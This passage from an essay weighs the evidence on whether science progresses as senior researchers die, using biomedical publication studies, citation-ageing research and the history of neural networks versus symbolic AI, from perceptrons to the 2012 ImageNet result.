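*Sources of Scientific Innovation* (2009) explains such differences by the type of idea. It distinguishes radical revolutions such as Darwin's, technical ones such as Einstein's, merely controversial proposals, and conservative innovations, and argues that different personal characteristics predict support for each. Sulloway also told Edge that how radical an innovation was, and how long the dispute about it lasted, helped predict how much age mattered. These claims are compatible with Messeri's. If most participants take sides after the new idea has become respectable, a figure for the whole dispute will mostly reflect that later stage, when younger scientists lead in supporting the idea, and can hide early support from senior scientists.

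Sulloway's data have been bitterly disputed. Frederic Townsend, a lawyer and commodities trader, checked parts of the book against original sources and argued that Sulloway had used evidence selectively. East Bay Express reports that three of the four expert reviewers of Townsend's critique recommended publishing it, and that Sulloway threatened to sue the journal. A Stanford statistician who had double-checked some of the data at Sulloway's request defended him as exceptionally careful, and Sulloway dismissed the criticisms as nitpicking. The journal's editorial, *Science, Sulloway, and Birth Order* (2016), reports that an attempt to repeat Sulloway's study of Reformation martyrs produced markedly different data, and it supports calls for an independent review of the book.

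The dispute was mainly about birth order, and the repeated study concerned martyrs rather than scientists, so neither is a direct reason to reject the age figures. But Sulloway's age and birth-order results both depend on judgements about who supported what. It would therefore be unwise to rely on the size of his age effect without an independent check.

Hull, McCann, Diamond and Sulloway all found at least some tendency for younger scientists to be more receptive to new theories. Fischer quotes the philosopher Brad Wray as calling Planck's principle a myth. This is right about the strong version of the principle, because many scientists did change their minds, but it goes too far if it means that age never matters. The historical cases are unlikely to settle the matter. *Testing Philosophical Claims about Science* observes that case studies could in principle refute a general claim about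 science but rarely do, because critics can raise too many objections to how researchers chose and carried them out. A study of fields whose leading scientists died tests a different part of Planck's idea, because it measures who enters a field rather than who changes their mind.

### Studying only the winners

Darwin's theory, the oxygen theory and plate tectonics all won because later evidence supported them. In a sample of such theories, anyone who accepts new ideas quickly looks perceptive and anyone who resists them looks stubborn. For example, suppose ten new theories appear and two are right. One scientist accepts all ten, while another accepts one of the right theories and rejects the other nine. A study of only the two right theories would find that the first scientist was right both times and the second was right once. Across all ten theories, the first was right twice and the second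 nine times.

These studies cannot show whether young scientists are better at recognising good ideas or simply accept more ideas of every kind. Sulloway's data suggest that support from young scientists is not a reliable sign that a theory is true. Young scientists strongly favoured psychoanalysis, but psychologists have since abandoned many of its claims. In the dispute over spontaneous generation, older scientists slightly favoured the side that was right about how living things arise.

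Polywater is a more direct test because it was a new idea that failed. Diamond's *The Polywater Episode and the Appraisal of Theories* (1988) compared the ages of researchers who supported it, opposed it or were neutral. Young scientists were no more likely than older ones to believe in it, which counts against the idea that they are generally more credulous. But this is one short episode, and Diamond had to infer people's positions from what they wrote. *Polywater and HPS* (2026), an essay on his study, praises his use of numbers and his choice of a failed idea, but argues that he studied the history mainly to test philosophers' claims, which may have limited the depth of his research.

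Other failed ideas should be studied in the same way. In *Case Studies in Pathological Science*, Rousseau argues that some scientists reached false conclusions about polywater, cold fusion and infinite dilution because they lost their objectivity. Scientists who resisted these ideas were right, but a study of successful revolutions leaves them out. Many more such cases would be needed to learn whether senior scientists' caution is useful on balance.

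People who resisted a correct theory may have had good reasons at the time. In *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019), an earth scientist who took part in the change recalls that colleagues adopted the theory because it accounted efficiently for their measurements. It had not yet been demonstrated, and a few major observations seemed to contradict it. Supporters set these observations aside until someone could explain them, but other geologists might have wanted the explanations first. Such resistance shows attachment to the old paradigm only if the evidence already outweighed these difficulties.

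Coding scientists' views from their publications has weaknesses. The sample omits scientists who never wrote about the theory, many of whom may have been unsure. Someone who changed their mind in 1861 but did not say so in print until 1867 looks like a late convert. Raters also know which theory won, so they may read a cautious sentence as a step towards acceptance in one author and as stubbornness in another. It is hardly possible to hide the outcome from them when the theory is as famous as Darwin's.

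Researchers can avoid hindsight by asking scientists about disputes that are still open. *Differences in psychologists' cognitive traits are associated with scientific divides* (2025) reports a survey that asked psychologists about controversial themes in their field and recorded their age, academic position, research areas and methods. Such surveys also reach people who have never published an opinion on the dispute. They cannot show which age group judged the evidence better until the dispute is settled, and surveys of AI researchers about future capabilities have the same limitation.

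## Publication records and the deaths of eminent scientists

Eminent scientists could hold back a field even if they were as open to new ideas as everyone else, because their presence might discourage newcomers, who would then enter only after those scientists had died. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by tracking small areas of biomedical research before and after a leading scientist in each died.

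### The deaths of 452 life scientists

The economists started with 12,935 elite academic life scientists, about 5% of the relevant workforce. These "stars" qualified through large grants, many citations, patents, early prizes or membership of a national academy. Between 1975 and 2003, 452 of them died prematurely, which here means only that they were still active in research. Their median age at death was 61.

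The economists then decided which papers belonged to each star's subfields. In the life sciences, the last author of a paper is usually the head of the laboratory. For every paper on which a star was last author in the final five years of life, the economists used an algorithm from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to find others on closely related topics, and they counted each set as a subfield. The algorithm compares words in titles and abstracts, along with keywords that professional indexers assign. It does not use citations or co-authorship, which the star's death might itself change.

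For example, the biologist Ira Herskowitz was last author on 12 papers in the five years before he died in 2003, which gave him 12 subfields. For one of those papers, about how yeast forms spores, the algorithm found 72 related articles. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields in all, and most pairs of subfields of the same star shared few or no papers.

Subfields grow and decline for many reasons, so each one needed a comparison. The economists looked for papers from the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, whose last author was a star of similar age who was still alive. One match for the yeast paper was an article on hepatitis C by Alan Perelson, whose PhD came within a year of Herskowitz's. The search produced 31,142 comparison subfields.

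The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in the subfields that lost a star with the change in the others. In simplified form, the model is

expected papers per year = exp(β₁ × *After* + β₂ × *After* × *Died* + other terms),

where *After* is 1 in the years following the death and 0 before it, and *Died* is 1 for subfields that lost their star. The other terms allow for lasting differences between subfields, the age of each subfield and the calendar year. Comparison subfields take the date of death from the subfield they match, so β₁ captures any change common to both groups and β₂ captures the effect of the death. In an invented example, outsiders' papers fall from 10 a year to 8 in the comparison subfields but only to 8.7 where the star died. The estimated effect is an increase of about 9%, even though both numbers fell.

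After a star's death, papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by outsiders, who had never written with the star, rose by 8.6% (95% confidence interval about 2.5% to 15%). The total rose by about 5%, which could be due to chance. Former co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so in a subfield that would otherwise have produced 100 papers, they would have written about 9 instead of 11, and outsiders about 97 instead of 89. Neither group's output had diverged noticeably from its comparison before the death. Outsiders' papers rose after both sudden and expected deaths.

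In an earlier working paper, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) reported the same 8.6% but judged the stars more harshly, saying they tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". In the published version, they call the implications for social welfare ambiguous, partly because the newcomers did not publish more overall, but wrote more in the dead star's subfields and less elsewhere. Gatekeeping, or control over who can enter a field, might also help a young field build on shared assumptions.

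The outsiders' papers were often influential. The number that ended up in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom half showed no clear change. The additional papers dealt with the subfield's central topics but drew on newer work, and they did not usually overturn what its members believed. Most of the growth was in papers that cited nothing from the subfield.

These results only partly fit Planck's idea. The field did change after a star's death, but the change came mostly from scientists in other subfields, many of them established, rather than from a new generation that had grown up with the new ideas. The star's existing competitors accounted for little of the growth.

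The effect also came mostly from stars who died younger, and was small and uncertain for older stars. If leaders obstructed their fields because age had made them rigid, the deaths of the oldest should have made the most difference. Older stars may have had less influence by the time they died, but the study gives little support to the idea that a field's oldest members are the ones holding it back.

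### Why outsiders stayed away

Few of the stars were in a position to keep others out by controlling grants or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of this research, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders instead stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge someone so eminent.

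They tested this by splitting the subfields at the median of various characteristics and estimating the effect for each half. The last four rows of the table cover only subfields whose stars had more citations than the median.

| Characteristic | Change in outsiders' papers, below median | Change in outsiders' papers, above median |
|---|---|---|
| Star's citations | +4% | +13% |
| Star's NIH funding | +1% | +18% |
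| Similarity of the subfield's papers to one another | +22% | +7% |
| How often the subfield's authors work in closed groups | +14% | +7% |
| Star's co-authors on NIH panels | +14% | −8% |
| Co-authors' share of the subfield's NIH funding | +19% | +9% |

The first two rows support the deterrence explanation, because outsiders moved in mainly after the deaths of the most eminent stars. The other rows suggest that some subfields stayed hard to enter. Growth was weaker where researchers shared a narrow set of topics or wrote mostly with one another, and where the star's co-authors still influenced funding, so co-authors could keep a field closed after the star's death.

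This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the main effect. Subfields with famous stars differ from others in many ways, so the economists treat these comparisons as correlations. Several of the estimated differences could also be due to chance. The 8% fall is especially uncertain because the data are also compatible with a rise of about 11%. Outsiders could also have stayed away for a reason unrelated to resistance, such as expecting the star to solve the best problems first.

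### Who tries out new ideas

Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, analysed the text of 20 million biomedical papers and found that younger researchers' papers were more likely to build on new ideas. Nature News' *Young scientists lead the way on fresh ideas* (2015) describes the method used in an earlier version of the study. A computer program recorded every phrase of up to three words in titles and abstracts, when it first appeared, and how often later papers used it. A paper counted as innovative if it was among the early papers to use a phrase that became popular. The most popular phrase was "polymerase chain reaction", a technique for copying DNA.

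The economists measured age as years since a scientist's first paper. Diverse reports that the probability of trying a new idea peaked within a few years of that paper and then declined steadily. The most innovative papers had an early-career first author, who usually does most of the research, and a mid-career last author, who usually supervises it. A study that looked only at senior authors' own choices would therefore miss their role in helping junior authors try new ideas.

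The study found no support for the argument that tenure makes scientists more willing to try risky ideas. A secure position may matter only when an idea is disreputable, which would reconcile this result with Messeri's finding that senior earth scientists were the first to accept that continents move. Accepting that theory in the early 1960s could damage a career, whereas using a new laboratory technique usually carries no stigma.

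The time it takes to retrain could explain much of the decline. The physicist Paul Ginsparg told Nature News that in some areas of biomedicine, learning a new set of ideas and refitting a laboratory might take a couple of years. He also wondered whether senior scientists mention new ideas deeper in their papers, where a search of titles and abstracts would miss them.

The measure also depends on hindsight, because the economists focused on ideas that had lasted to avoid rewarding people for following fashion. Their study, like those of successful scientific revolutions, therefore cannot show whether young researchers are better at choosing ideas or just try more of them.

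### How references age

Cui, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, studied many fields using a database of about 241 million articles. Their main results concern roughly 1.1 million people who had published at least ten papers over 20 years or more. The average age of the papers a scientist cited rose by about one month with each year of their career, going from eight years to twelve over 40 years.

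This drift is steady but slow. The references of a scientist who stopped reading new work would age by twelve months every year. On average, these scientists mostly kept up with their fields.

Scientists also differed widely around this average. In a subsample of 4,677 scientists, the age of their references rose by an average of 0.126 years per career year, with a standard deviation of 0.191 across individuals. If these rates follow a bell curve, the age of references fell over the course of a career for about a quarter of the scientists. Seniority alone is therefore not enough to infer that someone is out of touch with recent work.

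Of the fields in the study, computer science is the closest to AI. Its references were the most recent of any field, at 7.1 years old on average, but their average age rose by about five weeks with each year of a scientist's career, which is about the usual rate. After 30 years, the average would be about ten years. Working in a fast-moving field therefore does not seem to prevent the drift toward older references. Computer science also had fewer veterans than most fields. In 2015, about 13% of its scientists had been publishing for 20 years or more, compared with 23% in the social sciences.

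Cui and colleagues found that topics turned over more slowly in fields with more veterans. A rise in the share of veterans predicted a later slowdown in turnover better than a slowdown predicted a later rise. This suggests that ageing might cause the slowdown, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot identify the cause. Scientists who changed institution, took up new topics or worked with younger people cited newer papers. These scientists may already have been more interested in new work.

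The study also claims that older scientists actively resist new ideas. The share of their papers with at least one critical citation rose by about 15% over 30 years. But a computer model labelled citations as critical if they compared or contrasted two pieces of work, which need not be hostile. For example, a paper makes such a comparison when it reports that a new method beats an old one. The preprint is also inconsistent, since its methods section describes a negative relationship between age and criticism after adjustment for team size and the average age of the field.

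The group's 2026 article, *Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation* (Cui, Lin and colleagues), uses a better definition, counting a citation as critical only if it challenged, questioned or disagreed with the cited paper. People labelled 20,000 citations by hand, and senior scientists who checked 100 of the labels judged 89% to be accurate. But a criticism of this kind may be correct, and veterans may criticise more because they know of more past failures.

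The 2026 study also found, according to Pittwire, that older scientists produced more papers that combined existing ideas in new ways, but fewer "disruptive" ones, which later authors cite without citing the older work behind them. Larrègue and Gingras dispute that this measure of disruption captures innovation. The evidence on gatekeeping is more direct, because the finding that reviewers steer authors towards older work came from comparing preprints with the published versions of the same papers. However, authors may have changed their reference lists to satisfy a reviewer without changing their minds.

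Senior scientists can still do their best work, even though their work is less often disruptive. Clancy's *Age and the Impact of Innovations* describes a study of about 20,000 scientists in which each of a scientist's papers was about equally likely to be their most cited. Average citations fall with career age, but for the first 25 years or so this is largely because scientists publish more minor papers alongside a similar number of good ones. After that, the best papers decline too.

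Differences in who stays in research also complicate comparisons between juniors and seniors. Ohio State University's *Scientists hit their creative peak early in their careers* reports that the least innovative young biomedical scientists tended to stop publishing. The remaining seniors are therefore an unusually successful group, and comparing them with all juniors can hide a decline over each senior's career.

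### Gatekeeping and belief

All these studies measure what scientists work on, whom they cite and who enters a field, but none includes a survey of what scientists thought was true. A researcher can believe that a new method is better and still not use it, or use a fashionable method while doubting that it will lead to much progress.

Gatekeeping can hold back a field even if its senior and junior members have identical beliefs. Suppose an outsider thinks a new approach to a problem is probably right. A paper on it would be worth 10 points to her career if it were well received and 0 if not, while a safe paper in her own field would be worth 6. While the new field's leader is alive, she puts the chance of a good reception at 50%, which makes the paper worth 5 points on average, so she stays where she is. After the leader dies, she puts the chance at 70%, which makes it worth 7, so she enters.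 She enters because she expects a better reception, though her view of the approach is unchanged and the leader might even have welcomed her paper.

The reverse is also possible. Juniors can develop a correct idea that every senior member of their field rejects, if the seniors don't control money, jobs or publication. The publication record would then change rapidly, even though an anonymous survey would find a wide gap in belief between the generations.

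A change in a field after its leaders die is therefore poor evidence that they were biased, and it doesn't show whether a particular senior AI researcher's doubts about AI are sound. It does suggest that the range of published views can be narrower than the range of views people hold.

### How far the results apply to AI

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. Biomedical researchers mostly work in small, fairly separate subfields and depend heavily on one funding agency. In AI, a method such as deep learning can spread across almost every subfield, which means few individuals could dominate a comparable area.

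AI researchers also have more ways around a gatekeeper. They routinely post preprints, so a hostile reviewer can delay formal publication but can't stop colleagues from reading and testing the work. The largest conferences divide papers among thousands of reviewers. Companies pay for much of the research and can hire people whom academic committees have turned down. One eminent person's death or retirement is therefore likely to affect entry less in AI today than in the life sciences. Individuals may have had more power over the early funding of neural networks, when AI was smaller and had fewer sources of money.

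Azoulay and colleagues also expect access rules to tend to favour insiders where research needs expensive, specialised equipment. Training the most advanced AI models requires enormous computing power, which a few companies control, so an outsider may be able to publish a rival approach but not test it at the same scale. In the biomedical data, however, the estimates were similar for subfields that relied on large clinical trials and those that did not, although they were too imprecise to rule out a difference.

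Losing a collaborator may harm researchers more in a fast-moving field such as AI. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study by Esposito in which the premature loss of a collaborator reduced inventors' later patents more in fast-moving fields than in slow ones. That result concerns the collaborators of the person who died, and does not show whether outsiders would find it easier to enter the field.

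Publication records would also give an incomplete picture of gatekeeping in AI, because companies keep some of their research secret. A researcher who moves from a university to a company may seem to have abandoned a subject when they have only stopped publishing on it.

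## The history of the dispute between symbolic AI and neural networks

Majority opinion about neural networks has reversed several times since the 1950s, often within a single career. Neural networks raised great hopes around 1960, were out of favour by 1970, revived in the 1980s, lost ground in machine learning around 2000 and became the dominant approach in most of AI after 2012. Each reversal could have come from new evidence, money and equipment, researchers changing their minds or new people entering the field, and the mixture was different each time.

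### The perceptron and its limits

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s. Its core is a threshold unit that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The unit learns from labelled examples. When it wrongly outputs 0, training adds the inputs to the weights and lowers the threshold, and when it wrongly outputs 1, training does the reverse. If any setting of the weights and threshold classifies every example correctly, training will provably find one. Public expectations went far beyond this. In 1958 *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the machine eventually to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

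Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, leading symbolic researchers at MIT, analysed Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). Neither age nor training explains why they disagreed with Rosenblatt, since all three were born within about a year of one another and Minsky had written his doctoral thesis on neural networks.

The simplest limit concerns exclusive-or, the rule that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a unit with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold θ could compute it. The four possible pairs of inputs would require:

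- inputs 0 and 0, output 0: 0 ≤ θ
- inputs 1 and 0, output 1: *w*₁ > θ
- inputs 0 and 1, output 1: *w*₂ > θ
- inputs 1 and 1, output 0: *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ θ

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2θ. The first condition means θ is not negative, so 2θ is at least θ, and *w*₁ + *w*₂ must exceed θ. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no weights satisfy all four conditions, and longer training cannot find any.

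Adding a second layer lets the network compute exclusive-or. One unit outputs 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 0.5, which happens when at least one input is 1. Another outputs 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 1.5, which happens only when both inputs are 1. A third unit subtracts the second output from the first and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5, which happens only when exactly one input is 1.

Minsky and Papert's own theorems were more general. The perceptrons they studied had a layer of fixed detectors, each looking at some of the points in an image, followed by a single trained unit. They proved that such a machine can tell whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one detector looks at the entire image. They also proved that if each detector is limited to a fixed number of points, however large, the machine cannot tell whether a figure is in one piece for images of every size.

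These proofs apply to machines with one trained layer. Minsky and Papert had no comparable theorem about networks with several. They offered an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. Researchers had known since the 1940s that layered networks of threshold units can compute any logical function, but they lacked a good way to train the earlier layers. A small change to a weight usually leaves a threshold unit's output unchanged, so testing small changes doesn't show which way to adjust the weight.

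### How a limited result became a general verdict

Many people nevertheless came to believe that the book had shown neural networks to be a dead end. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, in a 1996 article in *Social Studies of Science*, calls this the official interpretation of the debate. He attributes it to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own authority structure and way of allocating resources. Specialists at the time read the results in several ways. On his account, the official interpretation helped legitimize symbolic AI, and people rewrote the official history again when neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

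Some evidence supports this. A few university laboratories led by symbolic researchers received much of the US defence money for AI, so the people with the most influence over the field had reason to welcome the broad reading. Rappa and Debackere (1991), in *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, also suggest that the critics may have discouraged others from entering neural network research. By their estimate, perhaps no more than a few hundred people worldwide worked on neural networks in the early 1970s. Rosenblatt, the best-known advocate of neural networks, died in an accident in 1971.

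The main challenge to Olazaran's account is that neural network research had stalled before the book appeared. Minsky and Papert made this argument in the expanded 1988 edition, writing that progress had nearly stopped for lack of adequate theory. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but other evidence points the same way. Bernard Widrow, who had built early networks at Stanford, had turned mainly to signal processing by the mid-1960s because he could not find a good way to train several layers.

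Hardware was another obstacle. A commenter on a forum post of Liu's essay *The perceptron controversy* says that early computers saved on expensive circuitry by reusing one small arithmetic unit. Neural networks need many multiplications, and special boards that did them in parallel could have been built but would have been unavoidably expensive. If that is right, better theory alone would not have brought the revival forward by decades.

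The technical and institutional accounts are compatible. By 1969, researchers had good evidence that neural networks had stalled but little evidence that they would stay stalled. Technical failure can explain why people left, and Olazaran's institutional account is most useful for explaining why researchers treated the question as closed, a conclusion that went beyond anything Minsky and Papert had proved.

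### The revival of the 1980s

Backpropagation supplied the missing training method. It replaces the threshold with a smooth curve *f*, so that a small change in any weight changes the output slightly. Let *z*ⱼ be the weighted sum entering unit *j*, and let δⱼ be the rate at which the network's error changes as *z*ⱼ changes. For a unit in an earlier layer,

δⱼ = *f*′(*z*ⱼ) × Σₖ *w*ⱼₖ δₖ,

where the sum runs over the units *k* that unit *j* feeds, and *w*ⱼₖ is the weight on each connection. The procedure works out δ for the output units first and then moves back through the layers. It changes the weight from unit *i* to unit *j* by −η*a*ᵢδⱼ, where *a*ᵢ is the output of unit *i* and η is a small step size. Every weight in the network therefore gets a direction in which to move, which a threshold unit could not provide.

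Paul Werbos worked out backpropagation in his 1974 thesis, but few people noticed, and the idea alone did not change opinion for a decade. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous in 1986, when they showed in *Nature* that networks trained with it develop useful internal features.

Rappa and Debackere write that the other causes of the revival included better technology for simulating networks, progress in neurobiology and the work of Rumelhart's research group. They estimate that the field grew from a few hundred researchers to several thousand by the end of the 1980s. Even if every early researcher had stayed, they would have been a small minority by then, so the growth came overwhelmingly from people entering the field from a variety of disciplines. The growth does not show that many committed symbolic researchers changed their minds.

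### Whether the young entered first

Rappa and Debackere asked in *Youth and Scientific Innovation* (1992, published in the journal *Minerva* in 1993) whether resistance to new ideas comes from age itself or from things that tend to go with it, such as professional standing and loyalty to a school of thought. They could test this in neural networks by comparing people who joined the field before it was respectable with people who joined afterwards.

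Rappa and Debackere searched publications from 1988 and 1989 for neural network researchers, found addresses for 2,037 people in 35 countries and sent each a twelve-page questionnaire in February 1990. They received 720 replies, 38% of the questionnaires that presumably arrived. They classed the earliest quarter of entrants to the field as pioneers, choosing that cutoff based on the field's history. Their 1991 analysis covered the 377 respondents who worked in universities and had entered the field either as students or after finishing their highest degree.

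| | Pioneers | Later entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of academics | 95 | 282 |
| Share who were students on entry | nearly 70% | about 54% |
| Average age on entry, students | 24.3 | 25.8 |
| Average age on entry, graduates | 34.3 | 37.0 |

Across all rows, the average entry age was about 27 for pioneers and 31 for later entrants. Younger people did tend to enter first, and so large a difference in the share of students would rarely occur by chance. But nearly a third of the pioneers had already finished their education and had, on average, about eight years of professional experience.

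Rappa and Debackere point out that retirement could have produced the difference. Pioneers who entered after graduating were about ten years older than those who entered as students, so more of them may have left the field by 1990. If 54% of the original pioneers had entered as students, as among later entrants, they would make up 70% of those who remained only if pioneers who entered after graduating were half as likely to stay. That would be a lot of extra attrition, but it is possible in a field that was unpopular for so long.

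If attrition is not the cause, the result goes against what Messeri's study of plate tectonics would predict, that established scientists lead while an idea is disreputable because they are best able to take the risk. Rappa and Debackere suggest that students might take the risk instead because they have no reputation to protect, need no grants of their own yet, and may not know which subjects their elders consider hopeless. A professor with tenure keeps the job after a failed project but can still lose the respect of colleagues. The two studies also measured different things, since earth scientists in the 1960s had to change their assumptions about a subject they already worked on, whereas the students were choosing their first subject.

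When researchers entered the field mattered more than whether they were students. Pioneers gave more weight than later entrants to the intellectual appeal of neural networks, and less to the opinions of leading researchers, other people's successes, funding and the prospect of recognition. Students and graduates gave similar answers on nearly all these points. In a later analysis of the survey, *An Analysis of Entry and Persistence among Scientists in an Emerging Field*, Rappa and Debackere (1995) again found that early entrants were less influenced by the research community, after allowing for cohort and experience.

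The selection theory predicts this, since an unpopular field offers little to people who do not already believe in it. There was also little sign that supervisors drove the choice, because pioneers and later entrants reported similar encouragement from theirs. However, some people were recalling decisions from many years earlier, and those who turned out to be right may remember being guided by the ideas alone.

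### The argument from systematicity

The revival also brought a new objection from the symbolic side. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is *systematic*, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think related ones. For example, anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John".

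A symbolic theory explains this easily. If thoughts are built from parts according to rules, a mind that has the parts and the rule for one sentence can also form the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network with one unit for each thought cannot explain this, because its designer could include the first unit and leave out the second. A designer could make a network systematic by giving it structured representations and processes that respond to the structure. But then, they said, the network would only be implementing a symbolic system, much as transistors implement a computer program. Connectionists therefore had to either leave systematicity unexplained or concede that the real explanation was symbolic.

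Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, replied that networks could represent structure without containing symbols in the ordinary sense. In his scheme, each word and each grammatical role is a list of numbers, or vector. Multiplying every number in a word's vector by every number in its role's vector gives a table, and adding the tables for all the words represents the sentence. As a small example, let John be (1, 0) and the girl (0, 1), and let the lover's role be (1, 0) and the role of the person loved (0, 1). With a row for each position in the word's vector and a column for each position in the role's, the sentences become:

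| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| John loves the girl | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| The girl loves John | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Adding the word vectors would give (1, 1) for both sentences and lose the difference between them. Smolensky's tables keep that difference, and multiplying a table by a role's vector recovers the word that fills the role. When the vectors are longer and their numbers less simple, each unit helps to represent many words and roles at once, so no single unit stands for John.

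Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that Smolensky's scheme was not enough. In a symbolic system, the symbol for John is physically present whenever the system represents a sentence about him, and it can affect what the system does next. In Smolensky's scheme, the symbol is present only in the sense that a calculation could recover it. They also objected that his scheme allows systematic thought but does not guarantee it, so it does not explain why people's thoughts are always systematic.

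Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an architecture that had to be systematic, while many connectionists would have been satisfied with a network that learned to be systematic. Experiments can test the second standard. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in 2018 that networks that had learned "walk twice" and the single command "jump" almost always failed to carry out "jump twice". In 2023 they reported that a network trained on a long series of varied small tasks generalised about as systematically as people did. That result counts against the claim that networks cannot be systematic without built-in symbols, but someone who shares Fodor's standard can reply that the network had to learn what a symbolic architecture would provide from the start.

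The systematicity argument had no visible effect on the growth of neural network research. It may have persuaded philosophers and linguists, but the engineers taking up neural networks wanted to recognise handwriting or predict prices, and systematicity had little bearing on whether the networks worked for these tasks.

### Two camps of changing size

*La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), published in English as *Neurons spike back*, used publications and citations to trace the size of the two camps. Work on neural networks was prominent in the early years, when it was part of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. Symbolic work was then dominant from the 1960s until about the 1990s, when the balance shifted back toward neural networks. According to the paper, the symbolic camp had long mocked and ostracised neural network researchers.

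Neural networks took the lead in publications well before the deep learning boom, which seems at odds with the pioneers' recollections. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio as writing that, until 2012, one important kind of neural network was "largely forsaken by the mainstream computer vision and machine-learning communities". Both descriptions can be true, because a count of publications includes work by chemists and engineers who used small neural networks as a tool, while the best-known machine learning conferences had moved on to other statistical methods.

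By 2012, the main rivals of neural networks in machine learning were other methods that learned from data, not symbolic systems. These methods needed less computation and had a clearer mathematical theory. Someone who doubted deep learning in 2010 may therefore have had no attachment to symbolic AI.

According to *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026), vision researchers were sceptical of neural networks because, on smaller sets of images, the networks had lost to deformable part models, which described an object as a set of parts that can shift relative to one another. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) quotes a 2009 judgement that deep learning models were "too slow for large-scale applications". This evidence warranted scepticism about what the networks could do at the time, but it was a weaker reason to doubt what they would do with far more data and faster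 machines.

### The 2012 ImageNet result

ImageNet is a database of more than 14 million images. From 2010, its organisers ran an annual contest in which programs assigned each picture to one of 1,000 classes. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* reports that nobody entered a deep learning model in the first two years, when the best error rate was 25.8%. The only deep learning entry in 2012, AlexNet, won with an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. By 2014, nearly all entries used deep learning.

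Two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet with their supervisor, Hinton, who was in his sixties. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small sets of weights to every part of an image. LeCun had trained networks of this kind to read handwritten digits in the late 1980s. The biggest changes since then were more labelled images and faster hardware. *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017) describes how the team split the network across two graphics chips, which do many calculations at once, to make the training feasible. Better resources persuaded people indirectly, by making it possible to run an experiment with a convincing result.

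The contest was also unusually good evidence because everyone worked on the same task, the organisers measured errors in the same way, and the winning margin, an error rate of 16.4% against 26%, was too large to blame on luck. Vision researchers could see that the winning system was better without accepting any connectionist theory of the mind.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) dates the switch to deep learning to between 2009 and 2012, partly because speech recognition researchers recognised its promise before AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition. In a 2018 interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Hinton recalled that a good number of leading speech researchers had come round to neural networks by then. This is direct testimony that researchers changed their minds, but Hinton had long championed neural networks and so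 had reason to remember the change favourably.

*Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) offers a more sceptical reading of 2012. For decades, contests with shared data had produced large improvements in tasks such as fingerprint and face recognition, using methods other than deep learning. If someone had entered a different strong method in 2012, it might have attracted similar investment and led to a similar series of improved successors. This cannot be tested directly, and no rival has since matched deep learning across so many tasks. But it is a reason to be cautious about later evidence, because once nearly all the money and talent go to one method, its continued lead partly reflects the effort people have put into it.

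### Who changed after 2012

Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026), in *Citations Are Late*, used a language model to classify preprint abstracts and measure how fast methods changed. In computer vision, the share of papers built on hand-designed image features fell from 45% in 2010 to 1% in 2019, while the share using deep networks rose from zero to about 79%. Most researchers in a field do not retire within nine years, so the deaths and retirements that Planck had in mind cannot explain much of this shift.

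New entrants could explain more of the fall in the share of papers about hand-designed features. If nobody had stopped writing such papers, the total number of papers would have had to grow 45-fold to bring their share down to 1%. The number of computer vision preprints grew very fast, so we cannot tell from the shares alone how much of the fall came from researchers switching methods and how much from new researchers joining the field.

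The same study also tracked a change of method among connectionists. In research on language, the share of papers using recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, fell from 43% in 2016 to 7% in 2022. The share using transformers, which process many words at once, rose from zero to 47%. Researchers replaced one kind of neural network with another about as quickly as vision researchers had dropped hand-designed features, so a method can change quickly without an older school dying out or admitting defeat.

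Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, tracked 5,359 individual researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012. For each year up to 2022, they used a language model to score, from 0 to 100, how similar each researcher's new papers were to their earlier ones. The average score was about 41, so most people's work changed a good deal.

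Researchers who published more moved less. After allowing for differences between individuals and years, each additional paper published in the previous year was associated with a similarity score about three points higher. Researchers who kept working with the same co-authors also moved less. Past citations had only a tiny effect, with the score rising about 1.5 points from the bottom to the top of the citation ranking, so eminence does little to explain why researchers stayed put.

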